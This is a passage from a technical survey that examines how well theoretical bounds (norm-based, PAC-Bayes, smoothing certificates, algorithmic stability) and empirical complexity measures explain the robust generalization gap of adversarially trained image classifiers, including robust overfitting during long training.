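The bound does not correctly predict the size of the difference, which is a better test. The robust gap is 2.24 times the standard gap. With pixel values between 0 and 1, B is 1 and ε is 8/255, so replacing B by B + ε raises the bound by about 3%. The rest of the increase in C comes from the width h and a logarithm of the depth, which appear in the adversarial bound but not in the standard bound that Xiao and colleagues compare it with. The width h includes the input layer, so it is at least 3,072, and with 19 layers the predicted ratio is above 5,000. The theory therefore predicts a robust gap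 about 3% larger than the standard gap if these network-size factors are ignored, and thousands of times larger if they are included.

The second row is also a problem for proportionality between the bound and the robust generalization gap. The standard-trained network has no gap, because it fails on every attacked picture in both the training and test sets, yet its bound is large. Xiao and colleagues exclude this case as degenerate. That is reasonable, but it means the bound can at best track the gap among networks that fit their training data.

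The evidence for W is somewhat better, because W can differ between networks for reasons the theory does not fix in advance. The gap in standard error is 2.5 times larger after adversarial training than after standard training, and the two norm products printed above differ by a factor of about 3.2. But the two comparisons come from different training settings, so the similarity may be accidental.

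Xiao and colleagues also reduced the norms using weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Networks trained with it had smaller norm products and smaller robust gaps than those trained without it, as the theory predicts. When they increased the penalty from 0.001 to 0.009, the norms kept falling, but training error rose. At 0.009 the network had 90% error on both training and test data, the same as guessing. Part of the reduction in the gap therefore came from networks no longer fitting the training set. Weight decay also affects more than the norms, so the experiment supports the predicted link between smaller norms and smaller gaps but does not show that the norms caused the change. The next section covers larger studies that correlate norms with the gap across many networks.

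### Spectral bounds and the disputed width factor

Three of the four authors had already argued against drawing strong conclusions from factors like h. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) instead derived a robust bound from a PAC-Bayes theorem, which covers networks whose weights are drawn at random around the trained values. If small random changes to the weights rarely alter the margins by more than γ/2, the guarantee carries over to the trained network.

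The adversary again causes difficulty, because changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation. An earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Farnia and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the loss has a gradient of at least κ near every picture, and it tends to infinity as κ approaches zero. Xiao, Sun and Luo instead study the robust margin, the smallest lead of the correct class over the whole perturbation set. The robust margins of two networks can be compared at a single perturbed picture, by the same reasoning as for worst-case losses, so no assumption about gradients is necessary. Up to constants and a small term for the failure probability, the gap is at most

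√( (B + ε)² · l² · h · ln(lh) · Φ / (γ²n) ), with Φ = Πⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖₂² · Σⱼ (‖Wⱼ‖_F² / ‖Wⱼ‖₂²).

Here ‖Wⱼ‖₂ is the spectral norm of layer j and ‖Wⱼ‖_F its Frobenius norm. The formula compares the robust training error at margin γ with the robust error on new data.

If ε is zero, this becomes a known bound for ordinary generalization, so the adversary's only explicit effect is to change B to B + ε. Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that the additional terms in previous robust bounds are "solely due to mathematical" issues and do not explain poor robust generalization. They look for the explanation in the spectral norms and margins of adversarially trained networks.

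This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2026 reading, in which C contributes directly to the gap. By the 2023 argument, the factor h in C is a product of the proof, and without the network-size factors only the 3% remains. The single adversarially trained VGG-19 has the same weights whether one measures standard or robust error, so the margins would then have to account for nearly all of the difference between 26.34% and 58.90%, which would require them to be about 2.2 times smaller on attacked pictures than on clean ones. This is possible, but the 2026 analysis does not test it because it uses the same W for both gaps.

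In the MNIST experiment in *Concave Certificates*, the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity did not grow sharply with network size. This supports the view that factors for network size in the bounds come from the proofs, but it is not direct evidence about the robust generalization gap. The paper's theory removes depth and width from the difference by tracking how fast the loss can grow as an image changes. However, its worst-case generalization bound relies on a perturbation budget that shrinks only as n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, halving that budget would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as much data.

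Xiao, Sun and Luo report that the spectral bound also exceeds 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, which is too large to be numerically useful.

### The limits of uniform convergence

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier robust bounds are vacuous because of the limits of uniform convergence that Nagarajan and Kolter identified. They illustrate the argument with a linear example.

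Each input consists of a weak signal, which is a fixed vector multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and Gaussian noise spread over a very large number of coordinates, with a squared length of about 32. Gradient descent produces a linear classifier in which the signal adds 4 points to the score of the correct label. On a new input, the noise adds almost nothing because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the test error is close to zero. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 more points because the classifier has memorized it.

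Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping the signals and labels the same, changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every reversed input wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

A uniform convergence bound has to hold for nearly all datasets, and on each of them for every classifier that gradient descent might return. Some dataset and its reversal must therefore both be among the datasets where the bound holds. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversal, so the bound cannot be much below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter observed a similar effect in a wide two-layer ReLU network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. They also argue that PAC-Bayes bounds converted to apply to a single network, like the spectral one above, have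 the same limitation. The argument does not apply to bounds based on the stability of the training algorithm.

The example carries over to robust risk only for very small perturbations. With n training inputs, the signal has length 2/√n, so an adversary who can move an input that far can erase the signal. The signal must be this weak for reversing the noise to change the prediction. With 50,000 inputs, the signal's length is about 0.009, compared with about 5.7 for the noise.

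There is a more basic reason why the argument may not matter for adversarial training. The argument shows that a uniform bound must be at least the error on the bad dataset minus the true error. Suppose that VGG-19 had such a dataset and got every picture in it wrong. For standard training, the bound would have to be at least 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, far above the true gap of 0.10. For adversarial training and robust error, it would have to be at least 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, which is less than the true gap of 0.59, so the argument would not rule out an accurate uniform bound for that network. The objection is strongest for networks that generalize well, and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 do not generalize well.

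The defect that Nagarajan and Kolter describe also cannot account for bounds like 10⁹, because on its own it would give a bound close to 1. The excess comes from the product of norms.

### A bound below 1 for random, smoothed networks

Mustafa and colleagues obtained robust bounds below 1 by certifying a different kind of predictor. They describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks in adversarial settings. Their threat model allows changes of Euclidean (ℓ2) length at most r.

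1. Replace the fixed weights by random ones. Training produces a distribution Q, here a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each weight, and every prediction uses weights freshly drawn from Q.
2. Smooth the predictions. For given weights, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the picture many times and return the class that the network chooses most often.
3. Define a stricter loss. Count a picture as an error if the smoothed network misclassifies it, or if the winning class is not far enough ahead to guarantee the same answer at every distance up to r.
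4. Measure the average of this loss on training data.
5. Apply a PAC-Bayes theorem to bound the same average on new data.

The second step is called randomized smoothing, a method introduced by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019. Suppose the network chooses "frog" for a share p of the noisy copies of a picture, with p above one half. The smoothed network then answers "frog" for every picture within the distance

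σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The hardest case is a flat boundary between "frog" and everything else. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the frog side, the picture is 1.28σ from the boundary, and no shorter move can make "frog" lose its majority. With σ = 0.5 the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

Smoothing solves two problems with the other bounds. PGD finds only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, which cannot support an upper bound on error, whereas the stricter loss is never below the worst-case loss. Smoothing also limits how quickly the answer can change with the picture. Whatever the weights are, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ with respect to the picture, so the bound can omit the product of the layers' norms.

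The fifth step compares Q with a prior Q₀, a distribution over weights chosen without looking at the data used for the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training loss, true loss) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. For an invented example, take a training loss of 0.30, a divergence of 1,000, n = 15,000 and δ = 0.01. The right-hand side is 0.067, and the largest true loss compatible with it is about 0.48. Had the divergence been 10,000, the limit would have been above 0.8.

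### The certificates and what they cost

Mustafa and colleagues used a small convolutional network with about 4.8 million parameters for MNIST, and a VGG-like network with 13 convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 41 million parameters for CIFAR-10. The bounds were non-vacuous for both networks and only slightly above the certified error on held-out images. The gap between certified training error and the bound was similar for the two networks, and Mustafa and colleagues infer that the divergence measures complexity better than the number of parameters does. This evidence is only suggestive because the dataset changed along with the network, but a bound based on the number of weights would have increased noticeably.

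The useful range of r depends on σ. With σ = 0.25, the CIFAR-10 bounds were better for weak adversaries but deteriorated sharply from about r = 0.7. This is mostly due to the sampling procedure, which uses 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. Even if the network assigns them all the same class, the guaranteed distance is only about 3.2σ, or 0.8.

These distances are not directly comparable with the usual 8/255 limit. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the largest distance the procedure can guarantee is about 1.6. The networks also received standardized images, in which pixel differences are about four times larger than on the scale from 0 to 1. If r refers to those images, the certificates cover changes about four times smaller on the original scale.

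Nobody can compute the averages over random weights and noise exactly, so the final bound includes corrections for sampling. Mustafa and colleagues drew 300 sets of weights. The correction for this step should depend on the number of draws, as it does in their appendix, but the theorem in the main text divides by the number of images instead. With 300 draws, the correct term can add about nine percentage points to the bound.

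Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours even on eight A100 graphics processors. The method is also sensitive to training choices. Training failed to converge when the prior variance was above 0.015, and the CIFAR-10 bounds were vacuous without a penalty on the divergence.

The prior is even more important. Mustafa and colleagues trained its mean on 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set, then used the remaining 30% (15,000 images) to adjust the distribution and compute the certificate. This is valid because the theorem requires the prior to be independent only of the data used to compute the certificate. When they used a prior that had not been trained on any data, the resulting CIFAR-10 network was no better than random guessing. On MNIST, learning the prior from half of the data greatly reduced the generalization gap.

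Most of the learning therefore takes place before the theorem applies. One could instead hold out the 15,000 images, finish training on the other 35,000, and test the smoothed network on the held-out images. A standard inequality would then guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the true certified error exceeds the measured error by at most about 1.2 percentage points. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes certificate is that training can use all the images. But it explains much less about generalization than the size of the network suggests, because it accounts only for the last adjustment to a network that already generalizes.

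### Why the usual networks remain uncertified

The certificates do not transfer to the networks on the leaderboard, because an ordinary adversarially trained network has fixed weights and classifies a picture in one pass without noise. Adding noise only when computing the certificate is not enough. Mustafa and colleagues got poor certificates when they smoothed networks they had trained without noise.

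Random weights alone would not be enough either. Mustafa and colleagues prove for a linear classifier that adding random variation to the weights raises the expected worst-case loss, because it lengthens the weight vector on average, and a longer vector lets the adversary change the output more. Smoothing offsets this increase. Converting the guarantee for random weights into one for a single fixed network requires a proof that small weight changes hardly affect the margins. The proofs available for deep networks depend on the product of spectral norms, which again gives bounds above 10⁹.

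The certified networks also behave differently from the networks whose gap needs explaining. After ordinary adversarial training, VGG-19 had almost no robust training error and a gap of 59 points between robust training and test error. In the certified networks, the divergence penalty stops the weights from moving far to fit the remaining training images, and the gap between certified training and test error is small. Mustafa and colleagues expected adversarial training to widen this gap, as it does in ordinary networks, and were surprised that it improved their certificates without widening it much. Their theorem correctly bounds the error of predictors built to satisfy it, but it does not predict the 59-point gap.

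## Whether complexity measures rank networks by their robust generalization gap

A bound that was always a billion times the true gap would be useless as a guarantee, but an engineer could still use it to tell which of two networks has the smaller gap, and a theorist could use it to learn which properties of a network control the gap. The bounds for VGG networks are too large by at least that factor, so at best they can rank networks correctly.

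Networks trained on the same data under the same threat model have the same n, B and ε, so their ranking under a bound depends on the remaining terms, such as the norms of the layers and the margin. Researchers call such a term a complexity measure and test it across many trained networks.

### Kendall's rank correlation

The usual score for such a test is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It looks at every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap:

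τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Suppose networks A, B, C and D have gaps of 10, 20, 35 and 50 points, and a bound gives them values of 2, 7, 5 and 9 billion. The bound orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Dividing every value by a billion would not change τ. A τ of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and a measure unrelated to the gap has a τ of about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.35 means that about two-thirds of the pairs are in the right order.

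### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255. They varied eight choices: the architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two Wide ResNets), the training method, the number of attack steps in training (1 or 10), the optimizer, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data, and early stopping. The training methods were ordinary training, standard adversarial training, and two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. MART gives more weight to images the network misclassifies.

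The number of attack steps matters only for the three adversarial methods, so there are seven combinations of method and steps. The other six choices allow 192 combinations, giving 7 × 192 = 1,344 in total. By this count, about a seventh of the networks had no adversarial training.

Kim and colleagues attacked every network with ten steps of PGD and found robust generalization gaps between 0 and 70 percentage points. They did not use stronger attacks on every network because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. For 30 networks from RobustBench, they computed the gap with both PGD and AutoAttack, and the two results were almost proportional for all but two networks.

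They computed each measure on the training set only. The table gives each measure's τ with the gap, first for all networks, then for those with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training pictures, and finally averaged over narrow groups of networks with nearly the same loss on those pictures.

| Measure | All networks | Loss at most 1.5 | Similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.23 |
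| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, attacked pictures | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Loss on attacked pictures | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Margin on attacked pictures | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is set to one. Sharpness is the largest rise in training loss that a small change to the weights can cause. The input-gradient norm measures how quickly the loss changes as a clean image changes.

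### Measures of how well a network fits its training set

The robust generalization gap correlates most strongly with the loss and the margin on attacked training pictures. The margin is the correct class's lead in predicted probability. Networks with a low loss or a wide margin tend to have large gaps.

This partly follows from the definition of the gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, because both measures are close substitutes for robust training accuracy. If two networks both have 50% robust test accuracy, but one has 60% robust training accuracy and the other has 100%, their gaps are 10 and 50 points, and the training loss is enough to tell which gap is larger. In this collection, robust training accuracy reached 100% but robust test accuracy never exceeded 65%, so much of the variation in the gap came from differences in robust training accuracy.

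Further regressions by Kim and colleagues confirm that the loss on attacked training pictures is a poor predictor of robust test accuracy. For networks where this loss was at most 1.5, they fitted linear formulas that combined it with one other measure. The formulas for the gap explained 86% to 91% of its variance, while those for robust test accuracy explained 4% to 48%. Adding a measure to a fitted formula cannot lower the share of variance explained, so the loss alone explains at most 4% of the variance in robust test accuracy.

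Kim and colleagues conclude that widening the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. The networks with high robust test accuracy did have moderate losses, between 0.5 and 1.0. But across all 1,344 networks, robust test accuracy tended to be higher when the loss on attacked training images was lower (τ = −0.58). A measure can therefore be associated with both a larger robust generalization gap and higher robust test accuracy.

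The measured gap grows as the margin widens, whereas the norm-based bounds shrink because they divide by the margin. This also counts against the theory but does not cleanly refute it, because the bounds depend on the margin in raw scores relative to the norms.

PAC-Bayes flatness has a similar problem, although it looks like the theory's best result. The measure is 1/σ′, where σ′ is the largest amount of random noise in the weights that raises the training error by less than ten percentage points. A high value means that the network tolerates little noise, so under this formula a τ of 0.59 means that sharper networks tend to have larger gaps, as PAC-Bayes theory would suggest. (Kim and colleagues describe a high value as flat, which contradicts their formula.) However, undefended networks, which have almost no gap, also count as very flat, because noise can hardly raise an error that is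 already close to 100%. Much of the correlation comes from this difference between undefended and defended networks. It falls to 0.26 among networks with a loss of at most 1.5, and turns negative among networks with similar losses.

The input-gradient norm is the most reliable measure, with a τ of −0.35 among networks with similar losses. It also correlated consistently with the gap across more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The negative sign is again unexpected, because bounds based on Lipschitz constants suggest that a network whose output changes quickly should generalize worse. This may be partly because the gradient of the loss shrinks as a network becomes confident about its training pictures, so a small gradient is also a sign of close fitting. Close fitting cannot be the full explanation, since the loss on clean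 training pictures had a τ of only 0.03 in the same comparison.

Kim and colleagues combined the two measures into a formula for the gap in percentage points:

gap ≈ 57.32 − 514.11 × (input-gradient norm) − 23.87 × (loss on attacked training pictures).

Its τ is 0.81 for networks with a loss of at most 1.5. The prediction is numerical, but its coefficients come from fitting measured gaps on CIFAR-10, not from a theorem.

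### Large spreads and Simpson's paradox

A correlation over all networks mixes many differences in training. To isolate them, Kim and colleagues also formed small groups of networks that differ in only one choice, computed τ within each group, and averaged the results. τ varied greatly between groups. For the product of spectral norms, varying only the batch size gave a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.47, close to the 0.49 that four networks in random order would give. When only the number of attack steps varied, each group contained a single pair, so its τ could only be 1 or −1, and the mean was 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.99. Some of the spread comes from the small size of the groups, but it still makes the measure an unreliable guide to any single comparison.

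Kim and colleagues argue that such averages can also hide real relationships through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They therefore held one choice fixed and ranked all the networks that shared it.

Fixing the architecture raised τ for the Frobenius norms from 0.18 to 0.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The logarithm of the product of the squared norms was roughly between 50 and 100 for ResNet-18, but between 140 and 200 for one of the Wide ResNets. The larger networks did not have systematically larger gaps (parameter count had a correlation of −0.03 with the gap), so comparisons across architectures were mostly noise. The product of spectral norms had almost no correlation with the gap even with the architecture fixed (0.03 ± 0.13).

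This helps reconcile the study with the VGG experiments, in which adversarial training increased both the norms and the gap, and weight decay reduced both. Those experiments compared networks within one family of architectures, where Kim and colleagues also find a positive correlation between Frobenius norms and the gap. The VGG experiments also varied weight decay, which changes the norms directly, whereas Kim and colleagues used the same weight decay for all their networks. Their result also limits what can be concluded from the VGG experiments, because a τ of 0.37 puts only about 68% of pairs in the right order and does not support bounds that rely on spectral norms.

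The norms ranked the RobustBench networks less well, as their training varied more freely. Even with the architecture fixed, the Frobenius product had a τ of 0.12 ± 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 ± 0.30 on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues suspect that differences in activation functions and training data affect the norms.

### Flatness and two definitions of success

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, reported a clear relationship between flatness and good robust generalization. They measured flatness by the average rise in the loss on attacked images when the weights are randomly changed. Kim and colleagues found a τ of −0.36 between this rise and the robust generalization gap, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

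The results conflict less than they seem to, because Stutz and colleagues compared flatness with the robust loss, while Kim and colleagues compared it with the robust generalization gap. When Kim and colleagues used robust test accuracy instead, they also found that flatter networks did better (τ = −0.42 between the rise in loss and accuracy). Flatness in this sense is associated with robustness, but it does not explain the difference between training and test performance.

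### Fragile measures

*Position* tests whether measures stay stable under modest changes in training, using a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. When the network was trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, the norm was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. When Adam's learning rate was reduced tenfold, the norm was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, then fell by four orders of magnitude as the set grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

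The path norm can also keep changing after the network has fitted every training picture. It slowly declined under gradient descent and rose under Adam. One cause is that many networks contain layers that rescale their inputs, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. *Position* proves that two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while their weights differ by orders of magnitude.

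A PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the errors on these datasets differ widely. A different PAC-Bayes bound, which uses the probability that random weights fit the training set, did track the difficulty of the data. This bound ignores most details of training, which could be a drawback for adversarially trained networks because their gap depends heavily on the training recipe.

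These experiments use ordinary training, so they do not establish that the measures are equally fragile under adversarial training. They do point to a limitation of the 1,344-model study, in which Kim and colleagues trained every network by gradient descent with the same learning-rate schedule, with or without a method that perturbs the weights. The path norm's τ of 0.63 among well-fitted networks might not hold for networks trained with Adam. On the RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, its τ was only 0.02 overall and 0.24 ± 0.26 with the architecture fixed.

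### Limiting the spectral norms

Correlations cannot settle whether a quantity controls the gap, because networks that differ in one measure usually differ in others too. A more direct test is to change the quantity during training. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, did this with the spectral norms in their PAC-Bayes bound. They choose a limit β and rescale any layer that exceeds it:

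W becomes W / max(1, ‖W‖₂/β).

With β = 1, no layer can stretch a vector, so the product of the norms is at most 1. The value of β was selected on 500 held-out images.

Spectral normalization raised the robust test accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations of length 2.44. The gain was 9 percentage points when training and attack used a single gradient step, and 11 points when they used 15 steps. It was 4 points for a third attack, which penalizes large perturbations instead of setting a fixed limit.

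The intervention clearly changed the quantity in the bound, as Farnia and colleagues report that the bounds for the two gradient attacks became about 100,000 times tighter. It also reduced the network's capacity to memorize. Adversarially trained AlexNet could fit CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, but it struggled to do so after normalization. An intervention like this is better evidence for the theory than a correlation. However, the networks in the main experiments had no weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, so the baseline networks were free to overfit, and another form of regularization might have produced some of the same gain.

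This result is compatible with the lack of correlation that Kim and colleagues found for spectral norms. They compared networks trained without a limit on the norms, whereas Farnia and colleagues forced the norms far below the level such training reaches. A strict limit may help even if the ordinary differences in norm between networks do not matter.

### Perturbing the weights

A second method targets flatness. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, observed that during adversarial training the loss became more sensitive to changes in the weights at the same time as the gap widened. Their method, AWP, attacks the weights as well as the pictures:

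1. Find adversarial perturbations for a batch of pictures.
2. Change the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, keeping the change in each layer below a small fraction of the layer's norm.
3. Compute the training gradient at the changed weights.
4. Undo the change and apply the gradient step to the original weights.

*S2O* includes this method as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, adding AWP to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 51.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a Wide ResNet.

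It is less clear that flatness produced these gains. Wu and colleagues found that among five training methods, the flatter networks had smaller gaps. Adversarial training with early stopping gave the flattest network and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on the training set. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting. In its experiments, small weight perturbations slightly improved the best robustness reached during training, while large ones reduced it considerably.

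Kim and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison, because AWP was one of their eight choices. They compared networks that differed only in whether training used AWP and whose loss on attacked training pictures was at most 1.5. Sharpness on attacked pictures had an average τ of 0.40 with the gap, so the sharper network more often had the larger gap, as Wu and colleagues would expect. The loss on attacked training pictures had a τ of −0.87 here, so how closely a network fitted its training set predicted the change in the gap much more reliably than sharpness did. A looser fit would not by itself raise test accuracy, so this leaves open why AWP produces better networks.

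### Optimizing weight statistics from a bound

The most recent method, *S2O*, starts from the PAC-Bayes bound by Xiao and colleagues, whose proof assumes that the random noise in different weights is independent. *S2O* allows the noise to be correlated, which adds norms and determinants of the correlation matrices to the bound. The new bound falls as the correlations weaken, so the method penalizes correlation during training.

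The step from this theorem to the training method is weak. A PAC-Bayes proof can use any noise that leaves the margins mostly intact, and the correlation terms in the new bound are smallest when the noise is independent, as originally assumed. Allowing correlations therefore does not by itself improve the guarantee for a given network. The theorem supports the method only if the correlations estimated for a trained network themselves affect generalization.

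The penalty also approximates the bound in several ways. It replaces the norms and determinants with a single Frobenius norm, estimates the correlations from the curvature of the loss, keeps only the part of that estimate that depends on the layer's inputs, and applies the result only to the last layer.

The method nevertheless improved robust accuracy at moderate settings. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD attacks.

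| Penalty strength | PGD, training | PGD, test | Gap | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

At a penalty strength of 0.1, the gap shrinks by 3.2 points, of which 2.3 come from higher test accuracy and the rest from lower training accuracy. The gap is smallest at 0.3, but two-thirds of that reduction comes from lower training accuracy. Compared with the network trained without the penalty, the network at 0.3 is still more accurate under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack. Selecting the network with the smallest gap would therefore give the least robust of the six under AutoAttack.

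*S2O* does check that the intended quantities changed. It reports weaker correlations and a larger determinant for part of the network's weights under two different estimation methods. This shows that the penalty affects the statistics in the bound, but not that those statistics caused the gain in accuracy. One could test that by comparing the method with an unrelated penalty that lowers robust training accuracy by the same amount but doesn't change the correlations.

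## Why robustness on test data falls during long training

Researchers use complexity measures to compare finished networks, but the robust generalization gap also changes while a single network trains. In ordinary deep learning, engineers usually train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling even after the network fits its training set. Rice and colleagues found that training this long seriously harms robustness on test data when the training is adversarial.

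Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a set of house number photographs.

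| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Clean test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

In the first three rows, clean test error fell slightly while robust test error rose by seven or eight points, so monitoring clean error alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness. The ImageNet figures are less certain, because those runs started from networks that others had already trained, and the final error fluctuated by about nine points.

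### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust test error is near its lowest. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images, because choosing it on the test set would bias the result. With a ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch where that error was lowest.

Early stopping also changed how newer training methods compared with standard adversarial training. At its best epoch, standard adversarial training reached 42.3% robust error on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 43.4% that TRADES had reported with the same architecture and attack. The TRADES result had looked like a large advance. TRADES overfitted too, and its robust error was 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

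None of the other remedies tested beat early stopping alone when training ran to the end. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each picture, ended with a robust test error of 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, ended at 49.1%. Only adding unlabelled pictures and stopping early gave a clear improvement, to 40.2%.

Later recipes added stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from many training steps, and AWP, a weight perturbation method. These reduce the late decline, but *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a large gap between robust training and test accuracy remains even with weight averaging and early stopping. A theory must therefore explain both this gap and the late rise in test error.

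### What bounds for a class of networks leave out

A VC bound has the same value at epoch 100 and epoch 200, even though the gap between robustness on training data and on test data grows, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the earlier network.

Norm-based bounds depend on the weights, so they can change during training. One could compute them at each epoch and check whether they rise with the gap between training and test robustness. That still would not explain why or when training moves the weights in a harmful direction.

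Longer training and larger networks have opposite effects on test robustness, although both increase the network's capacity to fit the training set. Rice and colleagues varied the width of their Wide ResNets and found that the widest ones had lower robust test error, both at the best epoch and at the end of training. Robust overfitting occurred at every width. Treating longer training as a way of enlarging the hypothesis class therefore does not help explain the fall in robustness.

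### Algorithmic stability

A theory that includes training time has to describe the training algorithm. Algorithmic stability describes it by measuring how much the trained network depends on any single training example. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two resulting networks differ by at most s on every possible test example.

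If replacing any one training picture with a different one changes the trained network's loss on the original picture by at most s, then the expected generalization gap is at most s. The network trained with the replacement was not trained on the original picture, so its loss there is a loss on new data. Training on a picture therefore lowers the expected loss on it by at most s.

For ordinary training with a convex loss, Hardt, Recht and Singer computed s in 2016 by following two training runs side by side:

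1. Start both runs from the same weights and show them the pictures in the same order. Their training sets differ in one picture.
2. When both runs see the same picture, the distance between their weights does not grow. This requires a smooth loss, whose gradient has some Lipschitz constant β with respect to the weights, and a learning rate α of at most 1/β.
3. When the runs reach the picture that differs, the distance can grow by 2αL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This happens about once in n steps.
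4. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, so the losses differ by at most 2αL²T/n.

With plenty of data, this is small. The second step fails when there is an adversary, because the worst-case loss is not smooth even when the ordinary loss is. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and one input x, and its score for the correct label is wx. An attacker can lower the score to wx − ε|w|. As a function of w, this has slope x − ε when w is positive and x + ε when w is negative. The slopes at two weights on either side of zero therefore differ by 2ε, however close the weights are.

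The same thing can happen in a deep network. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient at the worst perturbation, and two almost identical networks may have their worst perturbations on opposite sides of the box, 2ε apart. If the gradient changes by at most L_z per unit change in the image, it can jump by up to 2L_zε. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports direct evidence of such jumps in trained networks. When the weights moved slightly in the direction of greatest curvature, the adversarial perturbations changed drastically and robust error rose sharply.

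Because of these jumps, the two runs can drift apart by 2αL_zε at every step, even when they see the same picture. For convex losses, Xiao and colleagues obtain

expected gap ≤ (2L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T),

where α_t is the learning rate at step t. The first term comes from the adversary. It grows with ε and with training time, and more data do not reduce it.

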